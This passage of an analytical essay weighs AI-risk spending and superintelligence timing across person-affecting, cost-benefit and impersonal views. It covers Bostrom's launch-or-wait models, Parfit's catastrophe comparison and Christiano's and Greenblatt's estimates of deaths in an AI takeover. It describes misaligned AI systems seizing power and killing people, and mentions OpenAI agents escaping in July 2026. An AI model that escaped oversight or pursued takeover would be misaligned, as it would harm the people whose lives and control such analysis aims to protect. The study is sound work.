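Alexander doubted that the calculation answered any question people face. He pointed out that animal welfare was the only near-term cause in Lifland's table that came close to AI. An ordinary person choosing between preventing the death of everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages would not decide by comparing healthy life-years.

He thought the effective altruism movement didn't follow such tables either, because at the time it spent more on global health than on animal welfare and AI risk combined. That balance has probably changed. GiveWell directed about $427 million in 2025, a total implied by the $303 million, or 71%, that went to programmes outside its top charities. The AI safety funders on Manifund's list gave more than $427 million that year, although GiveWell's total doesn't cover all the movement's spending on global health.

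Alexander added that a perfect philosopher would face many awkward questions before reaching longtermism. For example, human extinction would end factory farming, and someone who gives great weight to animals might have to count that in extinction's favour. He saw the value of future people as one of perhaps a dozen such puzzles, no more fundamental than the others. Lifland replied that if so many questions could reverse a conclusion based on the short term, that was a reason to include the future, whose value might outweigh all the other considerations.

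Alexander also explained that his own longtermism, "such as it is", rested on the thought that human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". This concedes the point Lifland most needed, because a view that counts only the people who die cannot make extinction worse than the sum of their deaths. The extra badness must come from the loss of later generations, or from something like Ord's broken chain between past and future. Lifland answered that the original post should have said so.

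Alexander's concession is smaller than it may look, though. He did not commit himself to counting trillions of future people, and by "extra bad" he might mean only that extinction is five or ten times as bad as the deaths alone. How much worse it has to be for his argument to work depends on the price of a life.

### Worth doing, underfunded, or first

AI safety is worth doing if its benefits exceed its costs, and they do under nearly every estimate above. Even the $104,000 per life for pandemic work is a sixty-seventh of the $7 million at the low end of the range American agencies use. Someone who gives future people no value can accept that AI safety is worth doing without a detailed model.

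Whether work on AI risk is underfunded depends on what the next dollar would otherwise fund. If it would go to ordinary government spending, the case for more funding is strong, and Lifland agreed that society as a whole should do more about existential risk. If it would buy malaria medicine, the answer depends on whether the next AI grant would save the life of someone alive today for less than roughly $4,000, which nobody knows.

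Ranking AI risk first means claiming that the next dollar does more good there than anywhere else. Despite the case he and Shulman made to governments, Thornley did not think donors could reach this conclusion by counting only present people. In a later exchange on the forum, he wrote that the more optimistic of their calculations implied about $9,000 per present life, enough to save about two people from malaria. Another participant replied that if a new $26 billion Manhattan Project cut the risk by one percentage point, each life would cost $325. Thornley granted that all such estimates had to be "a little vibes-based", because there is little evidence of how much any project reduces the risk.

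A modest concern for future people would be enough to rank AI risk first. At Cotra's $25,000 per life, AI work costs five to six times as much per life as GiveWell's charities, so it comes first among these options if extinction is at least six times as bad as the deaths alone. On Lewis's much more pessimistic figures, extinction would have to be more than a hundred times as bad. Todd's own range was 10 to 100. All of these are far below the factor of 12,500 implied by the smallest future population that Greaves and MacAskill consider, so a person can rank AI risk first while rejecting strong longtermism. But counting future people does not guarantee that ranking. Alexandrie and Eden's *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025) finds that preventing lesser disasters could matter as much if population never recovers from them.

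Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, splits its money among causes rather than putting one first. It has renewed its support for GiveWell's recommendations and planned to increase it in 2026, until the last dollar given there would do about as much good as the last dollar it spends elsewhere. A person choosing a career can't split their work that way, but Lifland thought personal fit could decide which cause to work on. Someone unusually good at AI safety research might do the most for people alive today by doing that research, even if a donation would do more good against malaria.

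## Why counting only existing people can favour building AI sooner

The comparison with malaria charities includes the people AI might kill but not the people it might save. Without superintelligence, nearly everyone alive today will die within a century, mostly from ageing and disease. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might find cures for both, so someone who counts only existing people has a reason to want it soon as well as a reason to fear it.

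Bostrom noted in his 2003 paper on astronomical waste, and argued briefly in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), that a person-affecting perspective favours speed. MacAskill predicted much the same in 2022. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom quantified the idea and found that people now alive could expect to live longer if somebody built superintelligence soon, even if it were quite likely to kill them all.

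He does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong in February 2026, he said he had meant to analyse the impersonal view too, but had put that off for future work that "might never get done". He also asked readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may die during the operation but will soon die without it. Some writers instead compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks that comparison fails because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

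His simplest model allows two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never.

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. (Life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30.)
2. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.
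3. If the launch fails, which happens with probability $x$, everyone dies at once.

Launching raises average life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%.$$

The general version uses $m_0$ and $m_1$ for the yearly risk of death before and after superintelligence, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ for the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now is then better than never launching if

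$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

The 97% cut-off depends on how much superintelligence would lengthen and improve people's lives. If it added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the cut-off would fall to 33%. It would rise to 67% if all 60 years were also twice as good.

The model assumes that everyone gets the new medicine. One LessWrong commenter asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires got it, in which case average remaining life would hardly change. If the medicine reached 1% of people, the average would be 53.6 years (0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40) and the cut-off would be about 25%. At 10%, the cut-off would be 77%.

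Bostrom defines the risk as the chance that AI kills everyone, which is narrower than the existential catastrophe that Carlsmith put at 7.9% and Ord at 10%. He points out that people might survive under a misaligned superintelligence, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than the cut-off.

### Why longer life matters more than greater wealth

Charles Jones had studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He asked how long a society should keep using AI that speeds up economic growth if every year of use carries the same small chance of extinction.

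In a simple version, let $g$ be the extra yearly growth, $\delta$ the yearly chance of extinction and $v$ the value of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by $g$ and costs an expected $\delta v$, so the society should stop when

$$v = \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

Suppose AI adds 10% growth a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The society should stop when $v$ reaches 10. If $v$ starts at 6, how long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, which is a common assumption, the society should run AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks somewhat faster, it should stop after about four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of about 4%.

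So greater wealth gives people who are already comfortable little reason to risk their lives. But Jones also found that they should accept a much larger risk if AI reduces deaths from ordinary causes. The benefit and the risk are then both measured in lives, and survival does not become less valuable as people grow richer. Bostrom's argument for building AI sooner therefore depends mainly on AI's medical benefits.

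### What the added layers change

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch, rather than choosing between now and never, while safety research reduces the risk. In this model, if the risk of launching today is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, people now alive do best if developers wait about eight months. At a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is about nine years. The wait is shorter if research progresses very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slowly, because waiting gains little. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best for people now alive.

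The table adds his next three assumptions one at a time. The cut-offs follow from his formulas, and the waits come from his tables for the case where the risk falls by a tenth each year.

| Assumptions, added in turn | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts the same | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
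| A 3% yearly discount on the future | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after superintelligence twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year of life worth less than the last | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting changes the cut-off most. At 3% a year, a life with 1,400 years ahead is worth about 33 years in today's terms, while an ordinary 40 years is worth about 18. Launching can then multiply the value of a life by less than 2, rather than by 35, so people have less reason to take the risk.

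LessWrong commenters called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and one said that a million or a billion years would have made immediate launch look right in almost every case. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He added that his fuller models do not favour immediate launch in all those cases even if people could live for a billion years. At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of a billion years is worth 33.3 years in today's terms, against 32.6 for 1,400 years.

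The better life would be after superintelligence, the stronger the case for launching sooner, but only up to a point, because a better future also makes it more important to reduce the risk of losing it. With a 3% annual discount rate and risk falling by a tenth each year, launching immediately is best only when the current risk is below about 34%, no matter how good life would be afterwards. Discounting can otherwise favour delay, but when life after superintelligence would be much better, it can favour launching sooner, because impatient people want that better life earlier.

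The last row assumes that people value their next ten years more than ten extra years after a thousand, which lengthens the waits a little. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once.

Bostrom also thinks that prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are badly off, favours an earlier launch. The sick and the old can't wait for better odds, and the poor have less to lose and tend to die sooner. What he calls the "full cup" view holds that about 70 years is a full life and further years add little. This view favours a later launch, on the grounds that superintelligence offers the old much less, while a failed launch would rob the young of the years they were due. Bostrom rejects it, arguing that people undervalue life after 70 because old age now brings pain and frailty.

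Even if no one gets extra weight, the best time to build AI depends on a person's age. An 80-year-old who wants to survive has reason to hurry, while a 20-year-old has more time to wait. Old people also care about their grandchildren, and their grandchildren care about them, so Bostrom expects these attachments to roughly cancel out.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's practical slogan comes from a more elaborate model in which the pace of safety research changes over time. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, so progress is moderate. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research, and he assumes a burst of progress. In his scenarios the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, then 25% a year for one year, then 5 or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk nearly halves in the first 1.3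 years.

So the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause before releasing it widely. If AGI would normally take ten years and the starting risk is 20%, he finds it best to build AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 8.7 years earlier than otherwise.

The recommended pauses largely reproduce his assumptions about when safety progress slows. In his table of best pauses for eight scenarios and seven levels of risk, 32 of the 44 pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes one period of safety progress ends and a slower one begins. The slogan would therefore change if research on the finished system paid off later or more slowly than he supposes. His model also assumes that all the danger comes at launch, so a finished AGI does no harm while researchers study it in a laboratory. That assumption is hard to accept after OpenAI's agents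 escaped in July 2026.

The pause should be shorter if AI systems just short of AGI made war or engineered pandemics more likely, because waiting would then be more dangerous. It should be longer if ageing could be cured without superintelligence. Bostrom also models safety tests that sometimes reveal how dangerous a system is, and finds that developers should use the results to decide when to launch rather than fix a date in advance.

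He warns that a badly implemented pause could be worse than none. A pause that came too early might convince people that pausing was pointless. AI projects might move to secret programmes, armies or less cooperative countries. Computers might get cheaper and algorithms better during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban, or require a system of control strong enough to become tyrannical. He does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is. A LessWrong critic replied that many of them describe pauses that fail, and so are not arguments against a pause that succeeds.

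Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to be careful, because that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. He admits that leads are now only a few months long. An international ban could last longer, but he thinks it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. He has more hope for short agreements in which rivals halt large training runs and allow inspections. The employees who signed the 2026 letter on pacing wanted society to have the option of slowing down later, which fits "slow to berth" fairly well.

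### The price of a year's delay

All of this depends on whether one more year of waiting is worth it. Suppose developers could launch today with a risk $p$ of killing everyone. If they wait a year, a fraction $m$ of people now living will die of other causes, and each of them would have had a chance $1-p$ of a very long life. Those who survive the year will face a lower risk when the launch comes. Differentiating Bostrom's formula for life expectancy shows that the delay pays if it cuts the risk by more than

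$$m(1-p)-\frac{1}{1400}.$$

The final fraction, which accounts for the ordinary year of life people enjoy while they wait, is only 0.07 percentage points. If we ignore it, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than yearly mortality times the chance of success.

Bostrom sets yearly mortality at 1 in 40, or 2.5%, because people who faced that risk every year would live another 40 years on average. But 2.5% of 8.3 billion people is more than 200 million deaths a year, while his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75%. The rates differ because a constant 2.5% assumes the same risk at every age, when most people die old. A young population can have 40 years left on average and still lose few of its members this year.

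| Risk if launched today | Cut needed to justify a year's delay, 2.5% mortality | Cut needed, 0.75% mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 points (impossible) | 0.67 points, or 67% of the risk |
| 5% | 2.3 points, or 46% of the risk | 0.64 points, or 13% of the risk |
| 20% | 1.9 points, or 10% of the risk | 0.53 points, or 3% of the risk |
| 50% | 1.2 points, or 2% of the risk | 0.30 points, or 0.6% of the risk |

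For a short delay, the real death rate is the right one, because superintelligence would help whoever was still alive to benefit. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using that rate lengthens the best wait from Bostrom's eight months to about 11 years. Developers should then launch when the risk has fallen to about 6%, rather than 19%. The 11 years is a slight overestimate, because people now living will die at a higher yearly rate as they age. The gap between the two results also narrows if one discounts at 3% and expects life to be twice as good after superintelligence. The required cut at a 20% risk is then 2.9 points with Bostrom's death rate and 1.5 points with the real one.

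One LessWrong commenter worried that anyone who reran the model each year would always find a reason to wait a little longer. That would happen only if the risk never fell, because as safety improves, the risk eventually falls low enough that launching is better than waiting.

The same rule shows how much the impersonal view differs. According to Bostrom, D. Binder published a model in 2021 that compares the danger of launching superintelligence with the background danger from other disasters. For someone who cares about humanity's long-run survival, $m$ is the yearly chance that something else ends civilisation for good, not the yearly chance that a person dies. Ord's 3% per century for engineered pandemics is about 0.03% a year, a twenty-fifth of 0.75%. If that were the main background danger and the AI risk were 20%, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the AI risk by as little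 as 0.024 percentage points.

### What people want, and who decides

The paper shocked Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his views of AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he doubts that it describes what people want. He thinks an average person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Many people, himself included, also care about future generations. He would consider it extreme paternalism to reply that people misunderstand their own interests and to launch anyway.

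Bostrom's numbers lend some support to Häggström's guess about the average person, which is not survey evidence. Leaving discounting aside, someone with the preferences Bostrom assumes would accept a coin flip between dying instantly and multiplying their remaining years by just over two and a half. Many people with 40 years left would surely refuse to risk them for an even chance of just over a hundred.

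Häggström's other main objection is about consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, but a few companies or governments would decide for everybody whether to build AI. He accepts that requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom does not discuss consent in his paper, an omission Häggström calls "shockingly elitist".

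Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, had raised a similar objection on LessWrong, arguing that the calculation puts a utilitarian planner in the patient's place. Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from an analysis of the risks. He also expected the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he saw the practical question as how people with some influence should nudge it. His reply defends doing the calculation but doesn't answer Häggström's demand, because a company could still use the calculation to justify launching without asking anyone.

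Häggström also suspects that Bostrom has left himself a way to answer anyone who calls his conclusion reckless, by saying he was only exploring one perspective. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and he fears that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, will read the paper as encouragement.

### Concern for humanity's survival

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the perspective itself. He compared it to asking what someone should do if they want to stay alive and don't mind killing others, and said that such an analysis should state its central assumption much more plainly. He pointed to Bostrom's unqualified statement that surgery is "the appropriate analogy". Bostrom did soften his claim that people would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the working paper he wrote that this "becomes clear", and on LessWrong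 that it "becomes plausible".

Habryka added that the same reasoning would have led every earlier generation to gamble humanity on a tiny chance of immortality. This doesn't quite follow, since in the simplest model the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of success is above 3%. But by that model, a generation with a 5% chance should have taken the gamble, and few people think it should have.

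Bostrom answered that he was isolating one part of a more complex ethics. He used the idea of a moral parliament, in which each moral view gets some seats and none gets its way on everything. He had earlier worked out what follows from counting all future people, and governments are even further from acting on that view. He noted that they spend far more on comforts for present citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, and often leave debts to later generations. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive has a happy life. He thought almost any politician would see universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if it shortened nobody's life.

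A modest concern for the future makes the best wait before launch much longer in Bostrom's basic timing model. Another commenter rebuilt the model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. People would expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. The launch moved back by at least four years in every case the commenter tried. At Bostrom's 2.5% annual mortality, about a quarter of the people now alive would die during the 11 years. The real death rate happens to give nearly the same wait with no concern for the future. The commenter also found an error in Bostrom's table, which lists a best wait of 14.3 years that should be about 31.4.

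Another critic objected to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can be read as the expected fraction of people who die. On the simplest model, killing 97% of humanity for certain to give the other 3% very long lives is then as good as taking a 97% chance of killing everyone. The critic thought the first option horrible but better than Bostrom's gamble, since the survivors could carry humanity on. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when average life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that actively killing people may differ morally from letting technology develop, and that people who dislike unequal outcomes have a reason to prefer a gamble in which everyone shares the same fate.

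### Supporters, and other ways to live longer

Some readers welcomed the paper. One wrote that a pause would probably cause "grave harm" to billions of living people by delaying medical progress, and that this view is taboo on LessWrong. He argued that people show little concern for the distant future in how they save, vote or have children, and cited a survey in which people, when asked plainly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. A critic replied that delayed medical progress is a lost benefit, not a harm. The supporter answered that forcibly stopping a surgeon from operating does harm the patient. He also admitted that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. By Bostrom's calculations, the level of risk matters less when the choice is between building AI now and never building it than when it is between now and next year.

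Another supporter saw superintelligence as the most promising way out of a dangerous age, and asked anyone who wanted a ban to suggest a different way out. The reply was that nuclear war and similar dangers together pose a risk of perhaps 1% a year and would probably not end the species, so they don't justify accepting a large AI risk in the next few years.

The best objection from within the person-affecting view is that there may be other ways to extend life. Critics proposed anti-ageing research, specialised AI for medicine, and cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later). One critic pointed out that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance of a medical breakthrough without superintelligence, although he accepts that such a breakthrough could justify a long postponement. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been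 slow and that hardly anybody signs up for cryonics, though he thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up the medicine. He agreed that if people could become safe both individually and as a civilisation, the person-affecting view would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace".

AI could also lead to outcomes worse than death. The commenter cousin_it feared that a few powerful people might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The possibility of such a future, which Bostrom's formulas leave out, would give existing people another reason for caution.

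### When the view favours haste and when it favours caution

Counting only existing people favours haste when superintelligence offers most of them a much longer or better life that they can't get any other way, and waiting does little to reduce the risk. For haste to be favoured, each year of waiting must lower the risk by less than about 0.75 percentage points multiplied by the chance of success. At a 5% risk, that means a year of safety work would remove less than about an eighth of the danger. At a 1% risk, haste is favoured unless a year would remove at least about two-thirds of it.

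Counting only existing people favours caution in several cases. If safety work is removing 3% or more of a 20% risk each year, existing people should wait. They should also wait if the medicine would reach only a few, or if a cure for ageing is likely to arrive anyway. If the benefit is small, no launch may be worth the risk. For example, if people would gain only 20 extra years of ordinary quality and there is no prospect of safety progress, they should reject any launch with a risk above a third. Young people should be much more patient than old people. An American of 30 has about a 0.2% chance of dying in the next year, so at a 20% AI risk, a year's delay is worthwhile for that person if it reduces the risk by more than 0.09 points. For a 70-year-old, whose risk of dying averages nearly 3% a year over the coming decade, the delay has to reduce the AI risk by about 2.2 points.

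Counting only existing people gives no reason to oppose safety work that doesn't delay AI, and most of the spending that Shulman and Thornley proposed is for work of this kind. But a listener who accepts Nanda's minimum of 1%, cares only about people now alive and expects AI to cure ageing has a stronger reason to oppose a pause than to fund safety research.

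## How each view weighs extinction against catastrophes with survivors

In Bostrom's timing model, superintelligence either kills everyone or keeps everyone healthy. Many of the futures researchers fear lie in between, such as a war that a few people survive, or a world where AI systems rule and people live on without power. How bad these are compared with extinction depends on whose lives count. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed this at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the biggest gap between peace and the 99% war. But he believed the gap between the two wars was "very much greater", because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years.

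With 8 billion people alive, a war that kills 99% of them causes 7.92 billion deaths, and a war that kills everyone causes 80 million more. For someone who counts only existing people, the difference between peace and the 99% war is therefore 99 times larger than the difference between the two wars. Someone who also counts future people, and assumes that survivors of the 99% war would rebuild, adds the future lives that only the war that kills everyone would prevent. Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the number of people still to come is 100 trillion, more than 12,000 times the number of deaths in the 99% war.

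Parfit's answer depends on the survivors recovering. Let $f$ be the size of humanity's future population after the 99% war, as a fraction of what it would have been without the war. The 99% war eliminates $1-f$ of that future population, and killing the survivors as well eliminates the remaining $f$. The second loss is larger than the first only if $f$ is above one half, and it is 99 times as large only if $f$ is 0.99.

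Economists' models of family size do not imply that $f$ would be high. Alexandrie and Eden point out that parents in these models respond to wages and wealth per person, and a war that destroyed equal shares of people and capital would change neither. Families would be no bigger than before, so the population would stay permanently smaller. After a war that destroyed 99% of both, $f$ would be 0.01, and the gap between peace and that war would be 99 times the gap between that war and extinction, whether one counted every future person or only the living. An older model in which land and food limit the population does predict full recovery, because the survivors would have more of both per person, but few economists think it describes modern fertility.

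Recovery from an AI catastrophe is more doubtful still, since the AI systems that killed most people might remain in charge. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) groups events that kill all humans with events that kill almost all. For AI, this grouping makes sense on either way of counting, because a few thousand survivors without control of the planet would leave their descendants little future.

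### Five outcomes on three views

In the table, 100 is the loss if everyone dies soon, as judged on that column's view, and 0 is no loss. Scores can be compared down a column but not across a row. The impersonal column assumes there will be 100 trillion future people.

| Outcome | Person-affecting view | Government cost-benefit analysis | Impersonal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies soon | 100 | 100 | 100 |
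| 99% die and the survivors rebuild completely | 99 | 99 | 0.008 |
| AI takes over for good, kills one person in ten and spares the rest | 10, more or less depending on how it treats the rest | 10, plus what people would pay to keep control | Up to 100 |
| People live comfortably, but poor values are locked in and halve the worth of the future | 0 | What people would pay to prevent it | 50 |
| Nobody has any more children, and the last people die of old age | Near 0 | What people would pay to prevent it | Almost 100 |

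The second row is Parfit's comparison. In cost-benefit analysis, a government normally counts only its own citizens. If the 80 million survivors included everyone in New Zealand, a New Zealand government analysis that counted only deaths would score the war at zero.

In the takeover row, the person-affecting score depends on how the AI systems treat the people they spare. If they kept everyone in misery, the score could pass 100. If they cured ageing and left people in comfort, the survivors might gain so much that the takeover counted as an improvement, for the same reason that Bostrom's model favours building AI soon. The impersonal score depends on what the AI systems do with the rest of the universe. The score is near 100 if they fill the universe with things of no value, and lower if they create a civilisation of happy digital minds.

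Among the worlds in which nobody suffers, the views disagree most sharply about the one in the lock-in row. In his reply to *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, MacAskill worried that people might solve the technical problem of controlling AI and then use it to lock in "highly suboptimal values". He thought the future lost a large share of its expected value this way. People who accept only the warning that AI might kill them have no reason to worry about lock-in. The score of 50 is only an assumption, and a locked-in future full of suffering would score above 100, since on the impersonal view it would be worse than no future at all.

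If humanity died out because no more children were born, nobody's life would be cut short, so this case separates the value of future people from the harm of dying. On the strict view that only harm to existing people counts, almost nothing about this outcome is bad apart from the grief of those who wanted children and the hardship of growing old with nobody younger to grow food or nurse the sick. On the impersonal view, it is nearly as bad as everyone dying tomorrow. Habryka's remark that politicians would treat universal infertility as a catastrophe is a good reason to doubt that many people hold the strict view.

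Cost-benefit analysis can count a childless end to humanity as a loss because it measures what people would pay to prevent it, whatever their reasons. At $7 million per life, each point on the scale is worth $70,000 per person. The outcome scores 1 if the average citizen would pay $70,000 to prevent it, and 50 if they would pay $3.5 million. High scores are imprecise because few people have that much money and economists derive the price of a life from small risks. Still, a government that counts only citizens now alive could put a price on humanity's continuation if those citizens cared about it.

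### How lay people answer Parfit's question

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess about what most people think in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They gave about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States a version of his comparison in which the lesser catastrophe kills 80% of the population. Most participants thought human extinction should be prevented. But only about a quarter thought the gap between losing 80% and losing everyone was bigger than the gap between no catastrophe and losing 80%.

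The share of people who thought the step to extinction was the worse one rose to nearly half when the catastrophe made people sterile and killed nobody. It also rose when the researchers asked people to think about long-term consequences, and it reached about three-quarters when they said that humanity, if it survived, would have a far better future than the present. Schubert and his colleagues concluded that most people give Parfit's "wrong" answer because they focus on the immediate deaths, and that many answer differently when the scenario doesn't include those deaths.

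This suggests that the public does not hold a person-affecting view on principle. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) found more directly that participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a later paper by Coleman and colleagues, surveyed people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at about 5%, but thought it would have to reach about 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. So ordinary people seem to give some weight to future lives, though much less than Parfit did. We can't tell from the experiments exactly how much, because participants' answers change so easily.

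### How many people an AI takeover would kill

Estimates of the danger from AI often give the chance of a takeover, but the case based on people alive today depends on the chance of dying in one. Paul Christiano published separate guesses for the two in 2023, when he was head of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

| Event | Christiano's guess |
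|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, around the arrival of powerful AI | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano's 46% is the sum of 22%, 9% and 15%, and his 20% chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI is the sum of 11% and 9%. So most people now alive survive in more than half of the cases that a longtermist would count as disasters. Nearly half of the danger to their lives comes from wars and similar upheavals rather than from AI systems seizing power. He warned that his answers changed from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure.

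He thought a takeover was about as likely to spare most people as to kill them, and his argument starts from how few resources it would take to keep people alive. He estimated that AI systems could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources they would eventually control by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and human societies spend far more than that on protecting landscapes or honouring gods that few people believe in. Even a slight wish to keep people alive, or to be rid of them, would therefore outweigh the gain. He thought the most likely cause of mass death was a conflict among AI systems, because a few days' lead can decide a war even if it hardly changes the total resources. Weak AI systems might also kill people because they had no safer way to hold on to power.

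Christiano was replying to Nate Soares, who had argued that an AI with no concern for people at all would kill them as a side effect of using the Earth. Soares answered that he had meant only that claim, and that whether AI would be so indifferent was a separate question. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans, but he expected such an AI to build an altered version of humanity to suit its own taste, which he counted as killing us.

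The most detailed breakdown is *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025 by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Greenblatt described the notes as "pretty low-effort". He defines a takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power, and he considers three ways people might then die.

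1. Industry could expand until it boiled the oceans or consumed the living world. Sparing people would probably delay this by less than a month, so a tiny motive would be enough. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that AI would have such a motive, either of its own or because some other power, perhaps an alien civilisation, might reward it. He allows a 20% chance that a tiny motive would fail, for example because rival AI systems were racing one another. After some adjustments he gives a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.
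2. AI systems might want people dead or altered beyond recognition. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.
3. Killing might help AI systems to win power or keep it. If industry has not already caused extinction, he expects this to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

Together these give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

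$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 51\%.$$

His argument depends mostly on the first step, which his critics attack. One reader put the chance that AI would care "even a little bit" at 10 to 15% at most, reasoning that training an AI to care about actual people, and not some distorted stand-in for them, would require most of the skill needed to prevent a takeover altogether. Another LessWrong user, who expected a takeover to kill about 89% of people, thought that some discovery might upset an AI's goals and turn it against humanity even at great cost to itself. There is no direct evidence yet for or against any of these numbers, because they concern the motives of systems that nobody has built.

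Under the argument from present lives, preventing an AI takeover is half as valuable if the takeover would kill half of people instead of everyone. Carlsmith's 7.9% chance of catastrophe, with a 60% chance that dangerous AI arrives within ten years, gave a 30-year-old a 4.7% risk of death, compared with 2% from everything else. If half of people survive, the risk falls to about 2.4%, only slightly above the risk from other causes. Lifland's $375 per life saved becomes $750. Shulman and Thornley's estimate changes little because they had already assumed that each American had only a five-in-nine chance of dying in a catastrophe. Lowering that chance to 50% reduces the benefit to Americans now alive from $517 billion to about $465 billion, still above the $400 billion cost.

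Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreement about the death toll, such as whether to expect 25% or 90% of people to die, probably shouldn't change much about what people do. That is right for anyone who counts the whole future, since humanity loses control of it either way. For someone who counts only people alive today, expecting 25% deaths rather than 90% makes preventing a takeover 3.6 times less valuable. On Lifland's figures, the cost of saving a life would rise from about $420 to $1,500, which would remove much of AI work's cost-effectiveness advantage over malaria programmes.

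### The argument that surviving futures differ in value

While some advocates were telling the public that AI might kill them, others who cared about the long term were shifting their focus away from extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by researchers at Forethought, the Oxford group where MacAskill works, argues that even strong longtermists should not make preventing existential catastrophe their only goal. It argues against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

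They split the value of an action into two parts. Let $P$ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the average value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript $b$ marks what happens if we do nothing useful, and $x$ what happens if we take the action. The gain from acting is

$$(P_x-P_b)\,K_b \;+\; P_x\,(K_x-K_b).$$

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making surviving futures better, which Maxipok leaves out.

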